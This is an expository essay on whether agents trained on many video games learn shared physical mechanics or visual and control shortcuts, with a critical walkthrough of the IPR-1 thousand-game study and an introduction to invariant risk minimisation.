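# Do agents trained on many games carry physical knowledge to new games, or only shortcuts?

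## What it means for physical knowledge to carry over to a new game

A game-playing agent is a program that reads the screen image and chooses which buttons to press. The best-known agents each mastered one game, as AlphaStar did with the strategy game StarCraft II. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift from such specialists to agents that use a single set of trained weights for many games. These newer agents tend to score higher on games they have never played when they have trained on more games. It is much less clear what they have learned that improves their scores. It could be something about how objects move and collide, or it could be simpler shortcuts.

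A *training game* is one used in at least one stage of training. A *held-out game* is used only for testing.

Suppose an agent has trained on several hundred platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges, and now starts a held-out one. The character runs right and reaches a gap. The agent presses jump at the right moment and the character lands on the far side, at the first try. At least four things could be behind that jump:

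- The agent expects gravity. "Expects" means only that its choices fit a world in which an unsupported character falls. An expectation about motion, force or contact that an agent brings to a game before playing it is a *physical prior*.
- It recognises the look of a platform game. A dark strip between two brick ledges went with pressing jump in hundreds of training games, so it presses jump. It would do the same if the strip were a harmless shadow.
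- It has learned which button usually jumps, and that running right and jumping a lot tends to pay. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, remark that moving up and to the right generally goes with progress in games. An agent with that habit could clear a gap without judging it at all.
- It has read about the game. Many agents build on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, and Luo and colleagues warn that public walkthroughs, gameplay and code may overlap with the pretraining data.

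Of the four explanations, only the expectation of gravity is physical knowledge, but several can be true at once. Even an agent with perfect knowledge of physics has to find the jump button, and all four could help explain a single successful jump.

### The parts of a game

To pull these explanations apart one needs a definition of a game that has a separate place for each. Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *IPR-1*, who trained an agent on about 1,000 games, treat every game as a partially observable Markov decision process: a system that moves from state to state as the player acts, while the player sees only part of the state. (A single frame of a platform game doesn't show whether the character is rising or falling.) Each game in their definition has its own transition function, its own rewards, and its own physics parameters, such as gravity, friction and mass. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues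 (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, write the drawing of the picture as a separate function, the renderer. With one more function for what the buttons do, a game becomes

$$G = (S, A, \kappa, T, \varphi, \rho, R, p_0).$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, meaning everything the game program keeps track of, and $p_0$ fixes the state in which a level starts. $A$ is the set of buttons. One step of play runs as follows:

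$$u_t = \kappa(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, u_t; \varphi), \qquad o_t = \rho(s_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, u_t).$$

The control mapping $\kappa$ turns the button $a_t$ into a command $u_t$, such as "jump". The transition function $T$, with physics parameters $\varphi$, produces the next state from the current state and the command. The renderer $\rho$ draws the frame $o_t$, and $R$ determines the reward. The agent receives only frames, and sometimes rewards, and has to choose its next button based on them.

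A *mechanic* is one rule inside $T$. Onoda and colleagues define it as a pair: a condition $c_m$ on the state and action, and a change $e_m$ that happens whenever the condition holds. In the deterministic, turn-based games they study, the whole transition function is the sum of the mechanics that fire. In the notation above,

$$T(s_t, u_t) = s_t \oplus \bigcup_{m \in M_t} e_m(s_t, u_t),$$

where $M_t$ is the set of mechanics whose condition holds at step $t$ and $\oplus$ applies their changes in the order the program lays down. Falling is a mechanic: the condition is that nothing solid lies under the character, and the effect is that its downward speed grows.

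The parameters $\varphi$ determine the size of each effect. If a character runs at $w$ tiles per second and leaves the ground at upward speed $v$, a jump on level ground lasts $2v/g$ seconds and covers $2wv/g$ tiles. With $w = 4$, $v = 10$ and $g = 40$, the jump lasts half a second and covers two tiles. If gravity is halved, the same jump covers four tiles, which may take the character past the far ledge and into the next pit. So an agent can understand the mechanic and still miss the jump because it carried over the wrong parameter value.

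Mechanics and their parameters are in $T$ and $\varphi$, appearance is in $\rho$, and controls are in $\kappa$. In principle, an experimenter can change any one of these without changing the others. Dubey and colleagues did this with human players, using a small platform game in which the character has to fetch a key and reach a door. In one version they replaced the pictures of objects and ladders with plain coloured blocks, which changes only the renderer. In another they reversed the arrow keys, which changes only the control mapping. In a third the ladders looked normal, but the player could climb them only by pressing up and then alternating right and left, which changes a mechanic but not the appearance.

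The split is less clean than the notation implies. To disturb players' sense of gravity, Dubey and colleagues rotated the whole game window by 90 degrees. Formally, this changes the renderer and leaves $T$ and $\varphi$ as they were. But everything now falls sideways on the screen, and someone who sees only the screen can't tell this from a game with sideways gravity. The knowledge an agent can carry from game to game is therefore an expectation about how motion looks, which depends on $T$ and $\rho$ together.

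A change in controls can also be hard to tell apart from a change in physics. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sort the differences between environments into starting state, dynamics, observation and reward. Controls have no type of their own because the formalism assumes a fixed set of actions, so if "left" starts to mean "right", that counts as a change in dynamics. Motion that no button causes still lets us separate physics from controls. For example, a character that has walked off a ledge falls with every key released, whatever the control mapping $\kappa$ is.

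Giving every game the same set of buttons doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on gameplay videos using a single gamepad layout with 16 buttons and four joystick values. This makes $A$ identical across games, but $\kappa$ can still differ. They note that players' custom button mappings can change what the same input means. When the same key does different things in different games, this is called *interface aliasing*. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an UP key that tilts the camera in one game and moves the character in another.

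### New levels, new games, new mechanics

The claim that an agent "generalises to games it hasn't seen" can rest on tests of very different difficulty. Kirk and colleagues describe these tests in terms of a *context*, which may be a random seed or a list of settings. The context stays fixed for an episode and determines everything about the environment except the set of actions. Training uses one set of contexts and testing uses another. How much a good test result means depends on which parts of the environment the contexts could change.

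The mildest test changes the level but keeps the game's rules and controls the same. In Procgen, a suite of game-like environments that generate their own levels, researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels of one game and test it on the full range of that game's levels. Success shows that the agent did more than memorise the 200 levels, but not whether what it learned would carry over to other games.

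A harder test keeps the game's rules but changes its physical properties. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies properties such as gravity or friction while keeping the reward fixed, and the agent never observes these properties directly. In this kind of test, it matters whether the new values fall within the training range. An agent trained on gravity between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal has to interpolate at 1.2 times normal and extrapolate at 3 times. Kirk and colleagues call an intermediate case combinatorial interpolation, where familiar values appear in a new combination. For example, if low gravity always came with slippery floors in training, the agent might be tested with low gravity on a rough floor.

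A new game of a known kind has different art, and probably different buttons and constants, but each of its mechanics appeared in some training game. The gap in the opening example is a case of this. An agent that had properly learned the shared mechanics could in principle play such a game well as soon as it had worked out the controls.

A game with new mechanics contains at least one rule that no training game had. Onoda and colleagues mention a tile that rotates any object placed on it. An agent can't infer what that tile does from knowing how objects fall or bounce, so it has to find out by playing or guess correctly.

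A researcher who reports results on a "held-out game" may have tested any of these. Luo and colleagues caution that a new mode of one title can change the rules substantially, while two different titles may share familiar controls and objectives. They add that success on a whole held-out game may come from shared navigation or object-use skills rather than from reasoning about unfamiliar rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, makes a similar distinction about training. It argues that more recorded play, or more tasks inside one world, mainly strengthens competence under fixed rules, whereas adding environments changes the rules. By that standard, a thousand games with the same six rules are less varied than their number suggests.

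The question is hard to study with existing benchmarks. Of the 55 environments Kirk and colleagues listed, only one varied the dynamics alone. Their explanation is that rearranging or repainting objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

### Zero-shot transfer and the human-normalised score

*Zero-shot transfer* is performance on a held-out game with no further training or calibration on it. In the formal version of Kirk and colleagues, the agent's policy $\pi$ comes out of the training contexts alone, and the quantity of interest is its expected total reward over the test contexts,

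$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{test}}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big].$$

A game is entirely new to an agent only if no part of the agent was trained on it. SIMA, an agent that follows language instructions in 3D games, learned to act without training on certain games, but Luo and colleagues point out that its image encoders had been fine-tuned on pictures from some of those games. Goat Simulator 3 was the only game left out of both stages.

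The condition is looser in another respect, because Kirk and colleagues allow a policy to use everything that has happened so far in the episode. An agent that makes a small hop, observes how high it went, and uses that to time a big jump still counts as zero-shot, even though it has learned something about the new game. *Test-time training*, which updates the network's weights while it plays or watches the new game, does not count.

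Raw scores from different games don't compare, since one game pays ten points for a coin and another pays a thousand. The usual remedy, which Zhang and colleagues also use for goal-directed play, is the *human-normalised score*:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{m - m_{\text{rnd}}}{m_{\text{hum}} - m_{\text{rnd}}},$$

where $m$ is the agent's result, $m_{\text{rnd}}$ that of random button presses and $m_{\text{hum}}$ that of a human player. If random play earns 200 points, a human 1,200 and the agent 700, the agent's score is $500/1000 = 0.5$.

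A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random play, and scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. When humans barely beat random play, the denominator is tiny, so a small gain in points greatly raises the score. If random play gets 200 points and a human gets 210, an agent that gets 220 scores 2.0. A few games like this can pull up the average across fifty games.

### Three readings of a rising score

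If the average human-normalised score on held-out games rises with the number of training games, one possible explanation is that the agent has learned mechanics the games share, such as gravity, contact and momentum, and applies them in the new game. Zhang and colleagues assume that many games look different and take different inputs but have the same physical and causal mechanisms, and that training on enough of them should teach an agent those mechanisms.

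A competing explanation is that the agent relies on *shortcuts*, cues in visual style, control layout or genre that predict the right action in the training games but aren't what makes it right. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which uses it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Magne and colleagues had to remove an especially clear shortcut from their training videos, which showed the player's gamepad in a corner of the screen with the pressed buttons lit up. They masked the gamepad so that a network couldn't read each action off the picture instead of predicting it from the gameplay.

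The remaining possibility is that training on many games mainly helps an agent learn a new one faster. Onoda and colleagues take this view when they ask how many times a mechanic must occur in an unfamiliar game before a world model (a network that predicts the next frame from past frames and an action) predicts the mechanic's effect correctly.

All three predict the rise, so the curve does little to distinguish them, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each training game has a 0.5% chance, independently of the others, of looking and handling enough like a given held-out game for its habits to work there. With $N$ training games, the chance of at least one such match is $1 - 0.995^N$, which is 39% for 100 games and 92% for 500. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens, even though the calculation assumes no knowledge of physics. The same formula gives the same curve if 0.5% is instead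 the chance that a training game contains the mechanic that matters in the held-out game.

Faster learning can also produce that shape, if each added game improves the agent's adjustments within an episode slightly less than the one before. The zero-shot condition doesn't rule this out, because it allows such adjustments. Each explanation may also account for only part of the rise. Part of an agent's score might come from knowledge of gravity and part from the jump button being where it usually is, and an average over held-out games combines the two.

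## The thousand-game experiment and its scaling curve

One such curve appears in IPR-1, which Zhang and colleagues released in November 2025 and presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. They trained copies of one agent, the Interactive Physical Reasoner (IPR), on larger and larger sets of games and tested each copy on games outside its training set. Copies trained on more games scored higher. They think the agent learned physics that the games share, but how the agent works and what its scores measure both allow other explanations.

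### The corpus

Of the 1,000 games in the corpus, 863 are old console titles, for machines such as the Nintendo NES, Sega Genesis and Game Boy, which run in an emulator. Another 134 are browser games, many with a modern physics engine and mouse controls. The last three are the commercial games Portal 2, Astroneer and Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues favoured console titles in which clear physical rules govern motion, so physical knowledge is probably more useful in this corpus than in a random sample of games, which would include card games and text adventures.

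For each game, the researchers recorded four minutes of play (14,400 frames at 60 frames a second) by at least two people, and brought in a third when the first two had very different scores. The whole corpus came to about 67 hours. They then cut menus, loading screens and cut-scenes, and removed some of the footage in which the player did nothing.

Annotators described every game on seven axes:

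| Axis | Examples of labels |
|---|---|
| Game category | platformer, shooter, racing, fighting |
| Control interface | NES controller, Genesis controller, mouse and keyboard |
| Visual complexity | from simple pixel art to detailed 3D |
| View | from the side, from above, through the character's eyes |
| Causal mechanism | combat, collection, punishment |
| Physical principle | gravity, contact, projectile motion, inertia, friction |
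| Difficulty of control | from trivial to hard |

The difficulty label is an estimate based on how often, and how unpredictably, the human players pressed buttons.

Annotators also tagged short segments of play with the character's actions ("jump", "dodge"), the physics involved (such as sliding under friction) and simple causal relations (such as a switch opening a door). The agent's training includes the action descriptions. The word "jump" is the same in every game, even when the animation and the button differ. So the annotators supplied part of the link between games before the agent had learned anything about gravity.

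### A vocabulary of actions

IPR consists of three networks, which the researchers train one after another. One produces a vocabulary of actions, one predicts what an action will lead to, and one picks actions.

The vocabulary is meant to handle interface aliasing, which creates contradictory training signals for a network that trains on raw key presses. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace key presses with an *action code*, a learned discrete symbol for what an action does on screen. They call their version PhysCode.

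Training uses pairs of frames from the human recordings, one, two or four frames apart. For each pair, the network receives:

- the appearance of the scene, as a list of numbers (*features*) from DINOv3, a pretrained image network;
- the *optical flow*, which records how far and in which direction each part of the picture moved between the two frames;
- a short text such as "move right and jump", which the language network T5 turns into numbers.

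A small network gives each of these inputs a weight and adds them up. A transformer reads eight consecutive sums and outputs a vector $z_t$, which the system replaces with the closest of 256 stored vectors. That stored vector, $c_t$, is the code. A decoder must then predict the later frame's features, $f_{t+\Delta}$, from only $c_t$ and the current frame's features, $f_t$.

The decoder already has the current frame, so the code is most useful when it describes what changes. If one code helps predict a character's rise in forty different platform games, training will tend to use that code in all forty, whichever button the players pressed. A mechanic that appears in many games could therefore end up with the same code in each.

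The loss function, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$L_{\text{code}} = \|\hat f_{t+\Delta} - f_{t+\Delta}\|_2^2 + \beta_1\|\mathrm{sg}[z_t] - c_t\|_2^2 + \beta_2\|z_t - \mathrm{sg}[c_t]\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the error of the decoder's prediction $\hat f_{t+\Delta}$. The other two keep the transformer's output and the stored codes close together, which matters because the decoder never gets $z_t$ itself. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat whatever is in its brackets as fixed, so the second term moves the code towards the output and the third moves the output towards the code. Both weights, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, are 0.25.

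Computing optical flow requires the later frame, which doesn't exist yet while the agent is playing. So the researchers blank out the flow half of the time in training and always at test time, when the network assigns codes from appearance and text alone. The network then has to infer the motion from what the scene looks like and what people call the action. This is one way visual shortcuts can get into a code meant to capture physics.

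Training also left most of the 256 codes rarely used. In recordings outside the training set, Zhang and colleagues found that only about 27 codes (10.5%) each accounted for more than 0.1% of the assignments. That may be enough for games with a simple controller, especially since an action in IPR is a sequence of four codes.

### Predicting and choosing

With the action code fixed, the researchers train a world model $P$. It takes the current features and a code, and outputs a prediction of the later features and a value $V$:

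$$(\hat f_{t+\Delta},\, V(f_t, c_t)) = P(f_t, c_t).$$

The value is an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect from here on if it takes this action. Training has two phases. In the first, the world model learns only to predict, from recorded play and without any rewards, with the loss

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \|\hat f_{t+\Delta} - f_{t+\Delta}\|_1 ,$$

which adds up the absolute errors over all features. Working with features instead of pixels is supposed to strip out details of drawing that differ from game to game, so that the remaining changes look more alike.

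In the second phase the researchers freeze the predictive layers and train the value output alone:

$$L_{\text{value}} = \ell\Big(V(f_t, c_t),\; r_t + \gamma \max_{c'} V^-(f_{t+\Delta}, c')\Big).$$

$\ell$ measures the gap between the current estimate and a target. The target is the reward $r_t$ just received plus the value of the best next action multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$. $V^-$ is a slowly updated copy of $V$, which keeps the target from shifting with every training step. Suppose an action earns 1 point and the best next action has a value of 10. The target is then $1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$, so training raises a current estimate of 8.

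The network that picks actions, the *policy*, is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model with about eight billion parameters. The researchers add one new token to its vocabulary for each action code, so that it can output actions in the same way as words. It first learns from 10,000 pairs of a frame and a human action. Then comes reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which works as follows:

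1. Given the frame $x_t$ and a goal $g$ in words, the policy generates eight different action sequences.
2. The world model predicts the outcome of each over five steps, feeding every prediction back in as the input for the next. The researchers call this imagination, since nothing happens in the game itself.
3. The value output gives each sequence $b$ a predicted return $\hat R_b$.
4. The system compares each return with the average of the eight, $\bar R$, and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_R$ (plus a tiny $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero):

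$$A_b = \frac{\hat R_b - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \varepsilon}.$$

5. An update makes sequences with a positive $A_b$ more likely and the others less likely.

The loss for this update, with $B = 8$ sequences, is

$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} A_b \log \pi(b \mid x_t, g) + \beta_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term implements step 5. If the average return is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, a sequence with a predicted return of 8 has $A_b = 1.5$, so lowering the loss means raising that sequence's probability $\pi$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from $\pi_0$, the policy before reinforcement learning began. It limits how much of the pretrained model's knowledge the updates can overwrite. After every real step in a game, the system makes four more updates on stored situations, using only imagined outcomes.

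During play, the policy again generates eight sequences, the world model scores them, and the agent carries out the best one. A small lookup table for each game translates the codes into buttons.

In principle, this design lets physical knowledge guide behaviour. When the world model predicts that the character will fall, the predicted return drops and the policy learns to jump. But the world model looks only five steps ahead. If each step spans at most four frames, as in the training of the action code, that is no more than a third of a second, and the jump in the earlier example lasted half a second. The value output has to estimate all later rewards, and it can do this without any physics by linking the look of a dark gap to the low rewards that followed such gaps in training. IPR might therefore clear a new gap by predicting a fall or by matching a familiar picture, and its score would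 be the same.

### Survival, curiosity and utility

Zhang and colleagues score every agent in three ways. *Survival* is how long the agent stays alive, whatever the game's own goal may be:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{L_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $L$ is the number of steps the agent lasts and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference length for that game, such as the median for random play.

Their appendix has a different formula. It divides the agent's average lifetime by a power of ten that depends on $L_{\text{rnd}}$, the average lifetime under random play:

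$$\text{survival} = \frac{L_{\text{agent}}}{10^{\lfloor \log_{10} L_{\text{rnd}} \rfloor + 1}}.$$

The divisor in this version jumps suddenly. If random play lasts 950 steps in one game, the divisor is 1,000, and an agent that lasts twice as long scores 1.9. If random play lasts 1,050 steps in another game, the divisor is 10,000, and an agent that lasts twice as long scores 0.21. Averaging such scores would give some games about nine times the weight of others for no good reason.

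*Curiosity* is supposed to measure how widely the agent explores. The researchers run the frames of an episode through CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, so that every frame becomes a point in a space of image features. They then compute the *magnitude* of this set of points, which is roughly the number of clearly different points in it. For two frames at distance $d$, the magnitude at scale $\tau$ is $2/(1 + e^{-\tau d})$. That is close to 1 if the frames are nearly identical and close to 2 if they are far apart. The final score is the area under the curve of magnitude against scale:

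$$\text{curiosity} = \mathrm{AUC}(M(\tau)).$$

Of the three scores, curiosity is the weakest evidence of physical knowledge. It uses CLIP features, which describe what a picture looks like, so visual variety raises the score whether or not the agent has learned anything. An agent that runs past changing scenery produces many distinct frames, while one that repeatedly jumps on the spot to find out how high the character goes produces very few, even though jumping may be the better way to learn about gravity.

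*Utility*, the human-normalised score, measures success at the game's own goal, by points, wins, completed puzzles or finishing time. Some of the raw results in the appendix produce odd scores. In one of the Streets of Rage games, random play earned 980 points, the human players 1,000 and IPR 6,580, which gives IPR a score of $5600/20 = 280$. That game alone would add 1.4 to an average over 200 games. In Mappy-Land the humans got 2 points and random play 20, so the denominator is negative, and IPR's 100 points turn into a score of about −4.4. Zhang and colleagues say they may clip scores "to a reasonable range", which they don't specify. They must have done something of the kind, since IPR's average utility is only 0.493.

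### Results on 200 games

The researchers compared IPR with other kinds of agent on 200 games with the same mix of genres, controls and physics as the full corpus. This comparison doesn't test transfer to new games because, according to the appendix, the action code was trained on the entire corpus, including these 200.

The competing systems include PPO and DQN, standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that learn by trial and error from rewards. DreamerV3, V-JEPA 2 and GenieRedux rely on world models. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a larger Qwen3-VL model play from written instructions without training on the games. Each of these has three variants, one for each objective. The table below gives a selection. All scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for humans, and a lower average rank is better.

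| Agent | Survival | Curiosity | Utility | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.8 |
| IPR | 0.252 | 1.173 | 0.493 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B without IPR | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.176 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, imitating humans | 0.099 | 0.812 | 0.368 | 13.3 |
| PPO for curiosity | 0.114 | 0.190 | 0.609 | 14.8 |
| PPO for utility | 0.120 | 0.220 | 0.534 | 14.7 |
| DQN for curiosity | 0.131 | 0.772 | 0.424 | 10.6 |
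| DreamerV3 for curiosity | 0.108 | 1.161 | 0.235 | 10.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 for curiosity | 0.100 | 1.402 | 0.146 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5 for survival | 0.140 | 0.127 | 0.263 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 for utility | 0.108 | 0.185 | 0.371 | 16.8 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 26.9 |

IPR has the best average rank among the trained and prompted agents and does much better than the vision-language model it started from. Its survival score is well ahead of the next best, GPT-5's 0.140, but only a quarter of the way from random play to human play. However, all three PPO variants and one DQN variant beat it on utility, the best of them scoring 0.609 to IPR's 0.493. On curiosity, IPR ranks fifth with 1.173, and a V-JEPA 2 variant ranks first with 1.402.

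That V-JEPA 2 variant scores higher than the human players on exploration, but it survives only slightly longer than random play and scores just 0.146 on utility. Evidently, an agent can cover a wide range of image features without playing the games well.

Oddly, some agents scored lower on the objective they trained for than variants trained for other objectives. The PPO variant trained for curiosity has the lowest curiosity score of the three PPO variants and the highest utility score. DreamerV3 scores 0.298 in utility when trained for survival and 0.139 when trained for utility. Either the objectives hardly steered the training, or scores vary widely between training runs. I would want to rule out the second explanation before reading much into small differences in this study, including those along the scaling curve.

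The comparison with GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, may be unfair. Zhang and colleagues print one example of the instructions they gave the prompted models, for a Game Boy game. It lists A for jumping and B for attacking, but its worked example of a jump presses B. If GPT-5 played from that text, the error put it at a disadvantage in a game where jumping matters.

### Which parts of IPR help on new games

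A smaller experiment measures transfer more directly. The researchers trained several variants of the agent on 200 games and tested them on 20 others. All variants use the same vision-language model and action code. The scores in this table are on a different scale from those above, so they can only be compared with each other.

| Variant | Survival | Curiosity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.62 | 2.14 | 0.89 |
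| with imitation of humans | 0.63 | 1.88 | 0.87 |
| with PPO | 1.00 | 1.79 | 1.23 |
| with GRPO | 0.95 | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| with imitation, then PPO | 0.57 | 1.86 | 0.77 |
| with imitation, then GRPO | 0.55 | 1.84 | 0.79 |
| IPR (GRPO and world model) | 0.76 | 2.77 | 1.34 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction is the key to better long-term physical reasoning, but their results only partly support this. GRPO without the world model raises utility on new games from 0.89 to 1.22, and the world model adds another 0.12, so about three quarters of the gain came without predicting consequences. The world model also lowers survival from 0.95 to 0.76, which is surprising if it helps the agent foresee falls and collisions. It mainly raises curiosity, a score that visual variety can inflate.

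Physics may still have played a part in the rest of the gain. An agent can also learn by trial and error how far a character jumps, and the action code may carry some knowledge of motion into every variant.

Imitation learning hurt performance, both alone and before reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to poor demonstrations overwriting useful knowledge in the pretrained model. But IPR's training also begins with 10,000 pairs of frames and human actions, the same number as in the imitation variants, and it isn't clear why this step harms those variants and not IPR.

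### The scaling curve

The researchers held out a group of games for the main transfer test. From the remaining games, they drew training sets of increasing size $N$, from a few tens to several hundred. Each set has about the same mix of physical mechanisms, causal mechanisms, controllers and visual styles as the whole pool. Otherwise, an agent trained on a larger set might do better only because that set happened to contain more platform games.

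For each $N$, they trained the action code, the world model and the policy only on that set of games, using the same settings throughout. They then froze all three and had the agent play full episodes of the held-out games, without fine-tuning or calibrating it to each game. The reported scores are averages over all episodes and games.

All three scores rose at every increase in $N$, but by smaller amounts as $N$ grew. Zhang and colleagues infer that training on many games helps IPR rely on "shared physical and causal patterns (e.g., gravity, contact, momentum)" rather than on visual style and controls.

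The paper shows the result as a graph, and the text gives no values for the points on it. The text also doesn't mention error bars or repeated training runs with different random seeds. A steady rise is still some evidence of a real effect. If $N$ made no difference and the scores varied only by chance, four points would be in rising order once in 24 tries, and five points once in 120. But the text doesn't give the number of points, and the rising order doesn't show how large the gain is. An increase in utility from 0.30 to 0.33 would fit the description as well as one from 0.1 to 0.5.

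The account of the test is also inconsistent in several places:

- **The number of held-out games.** The main paper has 50. The appendix first gives 20 as the default and later averages over 50. With 20 games, a single game with an extreme score has two and a half times as much influence on the average.
- **The training of the action code.** One passage of the appendix has the code trained on the entire corpus. The description of the transfer test excludes the held-out games from every stage, including this one. Both can be true if the researchers trained separate codes for the transfer test, which is what its description implies. If they used the code from the full corpus instead, the "held-out" games were training games for part of the agent.
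- **The size of the action code.** The transfer test uses 512 codes, supposedly as in the main paper, but the default elsewhere is 256. This may be a slip. If it isn't, it matters, because in a separate check of different sizes only 0.4% of 512 codes saw regular use. That is about two codes, which would leave little room for a rich vocabulary of physical effects.

Even if all of these points have harmless explanations, the curve is weak evidence that the agents learned about gravity, contact and momentum. Keeping the mix of games constant rules out a change in the mix as the cause of the rise, but it also means that examples of physics and possible shortcuts increase together. A set of 400 games has about ten times as many platform games as a set of 40, so it also has about ten times as much falling, side-on pixel art and pressing of the usual jump button. The larger set is also more likely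 to include a port or sequel of a held-out game.

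## The case that agents learn mechanics the games share

Training on more games gives an agent more examples of physics but also more possible shortcuts. People who think agents learn shared mechanics argue that physics carries over from game to game better than shortcuts do. In nearly all games, a character with nothing under it falls. But a dark strip in the floor may be a pit in one game, a shadow in the next and a shallow river in a third, and the button for jumping in one game may open a menu in another.

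Zhang and colleagues therefore see the variety of their games as an advantage, even though differences in art and controls usually cause an agent trained on one game at a time to fail.

The argument is that training on many games penalises shortcuts that work in only some of them. If an agent trains on one game in which every dark strip is a pit, it can safely jump at every dark strip. In a second game, where half of the strips are shadows, the same habit wastes jumps and loses points. Each further game that breaks the link increases the penalty, while having learned that characters fall remains useful. The agent could instead memorise separate habits for every game, but that takes more capacity with each game, and it still wouldn't have a way to choose the right habit in a held-out one.

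### Invariant prediction

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) turned this intuition into a training method. The paper compares the intuition to the discovery of gravitation. If a falling apple and the planets obey the same equation, the equation probably holds elsewhere too. The method needs data from several *environments*, meaning sources that differ in some conditions but share the relationship of interest. For an agent trained on many games, each game is an environment.

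In their main example, the task is to predict a quantity $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its consequence $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal N(0,1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ differs between environments. The gamepad overlay in the NitroGen videos was a consequence of this kind, since a button lit up because the player had pressed it. The best linear prediction from both variables is

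$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2 .$$

With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the weights are 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the consequence. With $\sigma^2 = 20$, they are 0.05 and 0.95. A network trained on the pooled data will therefore rely almost entirely on the consequence. But if it predicts from the cause, $X_1$, alone, the best weight is 1 in every environment.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for predictions with that property. It searches for a representation $\Phi$ of the input and a classifier $w$ on top of it such that $w$ is the best possible classifier in every training environment at once:

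$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. In the example, the constraint rules out $X_2$, because its best weight changes with $\sigma^2$.

### How many games it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments the method needs. In game terms, suppose an agent has to decide whether to jump ($y = 1$) or not ($y = -1$). Each frame contains an invariant feature $z_c$, whose link with $y$ is the same in every game, and $d$ spurious features $z_s$, whose links vary. In game $i$,

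$$z_c \sim \mathcal N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal N(y\mu_i,\ \sigma_i^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_s).$$

The agent sees only the frame $x$. The vector $\mu_i$ has one entry for each spurious feature, which gives the strength and direction of its link with jumping in that game. (There may be several invariant features, but one is enough here.)

Their theorem for a linear $f$ and $N$ training games has two parts:

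- If $N > d$ and the games differ enough, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint ignores the spurious features, unless its classifier ignores the input altogether. The resulting predictor has the same error in every game the model allows.
- If $N \le d$ and the vectors $\mu_i$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower training error than the invariant feature alone. IRM then prefers a shortcut.

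Consider an example with two spurious cues, a dark strip and a brick edge. Let every feature have variance 1, let $\mu_c = 1$, and let jumping be right half of the time. The links in three games are:

| Game | Dark strip | Brick edge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In this model, the best weight for a feature with mean $\pm m$ and variance $v$ is $2m/v$. A decision based on that feature alone is right with probability $F(m/\sqrt v)$, where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent that uses only the physics is therefore right $F(1) = 84\%$ of the time.

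Suppose the agent trains on A and B. The dark strip's best weight is 4 in A and 2 in B, so it violates the constraint. The brick edge does too. But the sum of the two cues has mean $\pm 3$ and variance 2 in both games, so its best weight is 3 in both. An agent that decides by $2z_c + 3(z_1 + z_2)$ satisfies the constraint and is right 99% of the time. If it ignored the physics and used only the sum, it would still be right 98% of the time.

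In game C, the cues' correlation with the right answer reverses, so the same agent is right only 20% of the time, while an agent using only the physics would still be right 84% of the time. Adding C to the training games forces IRM to drop both cues, because no combination of them has the same best weight in all three games.

However, the third game rules out the shortcut only if its links don't add up to 3. If they were 3 and 0, for example, the shortcut would still work, and adding a thousand more games with the same sum wouldn't change that.

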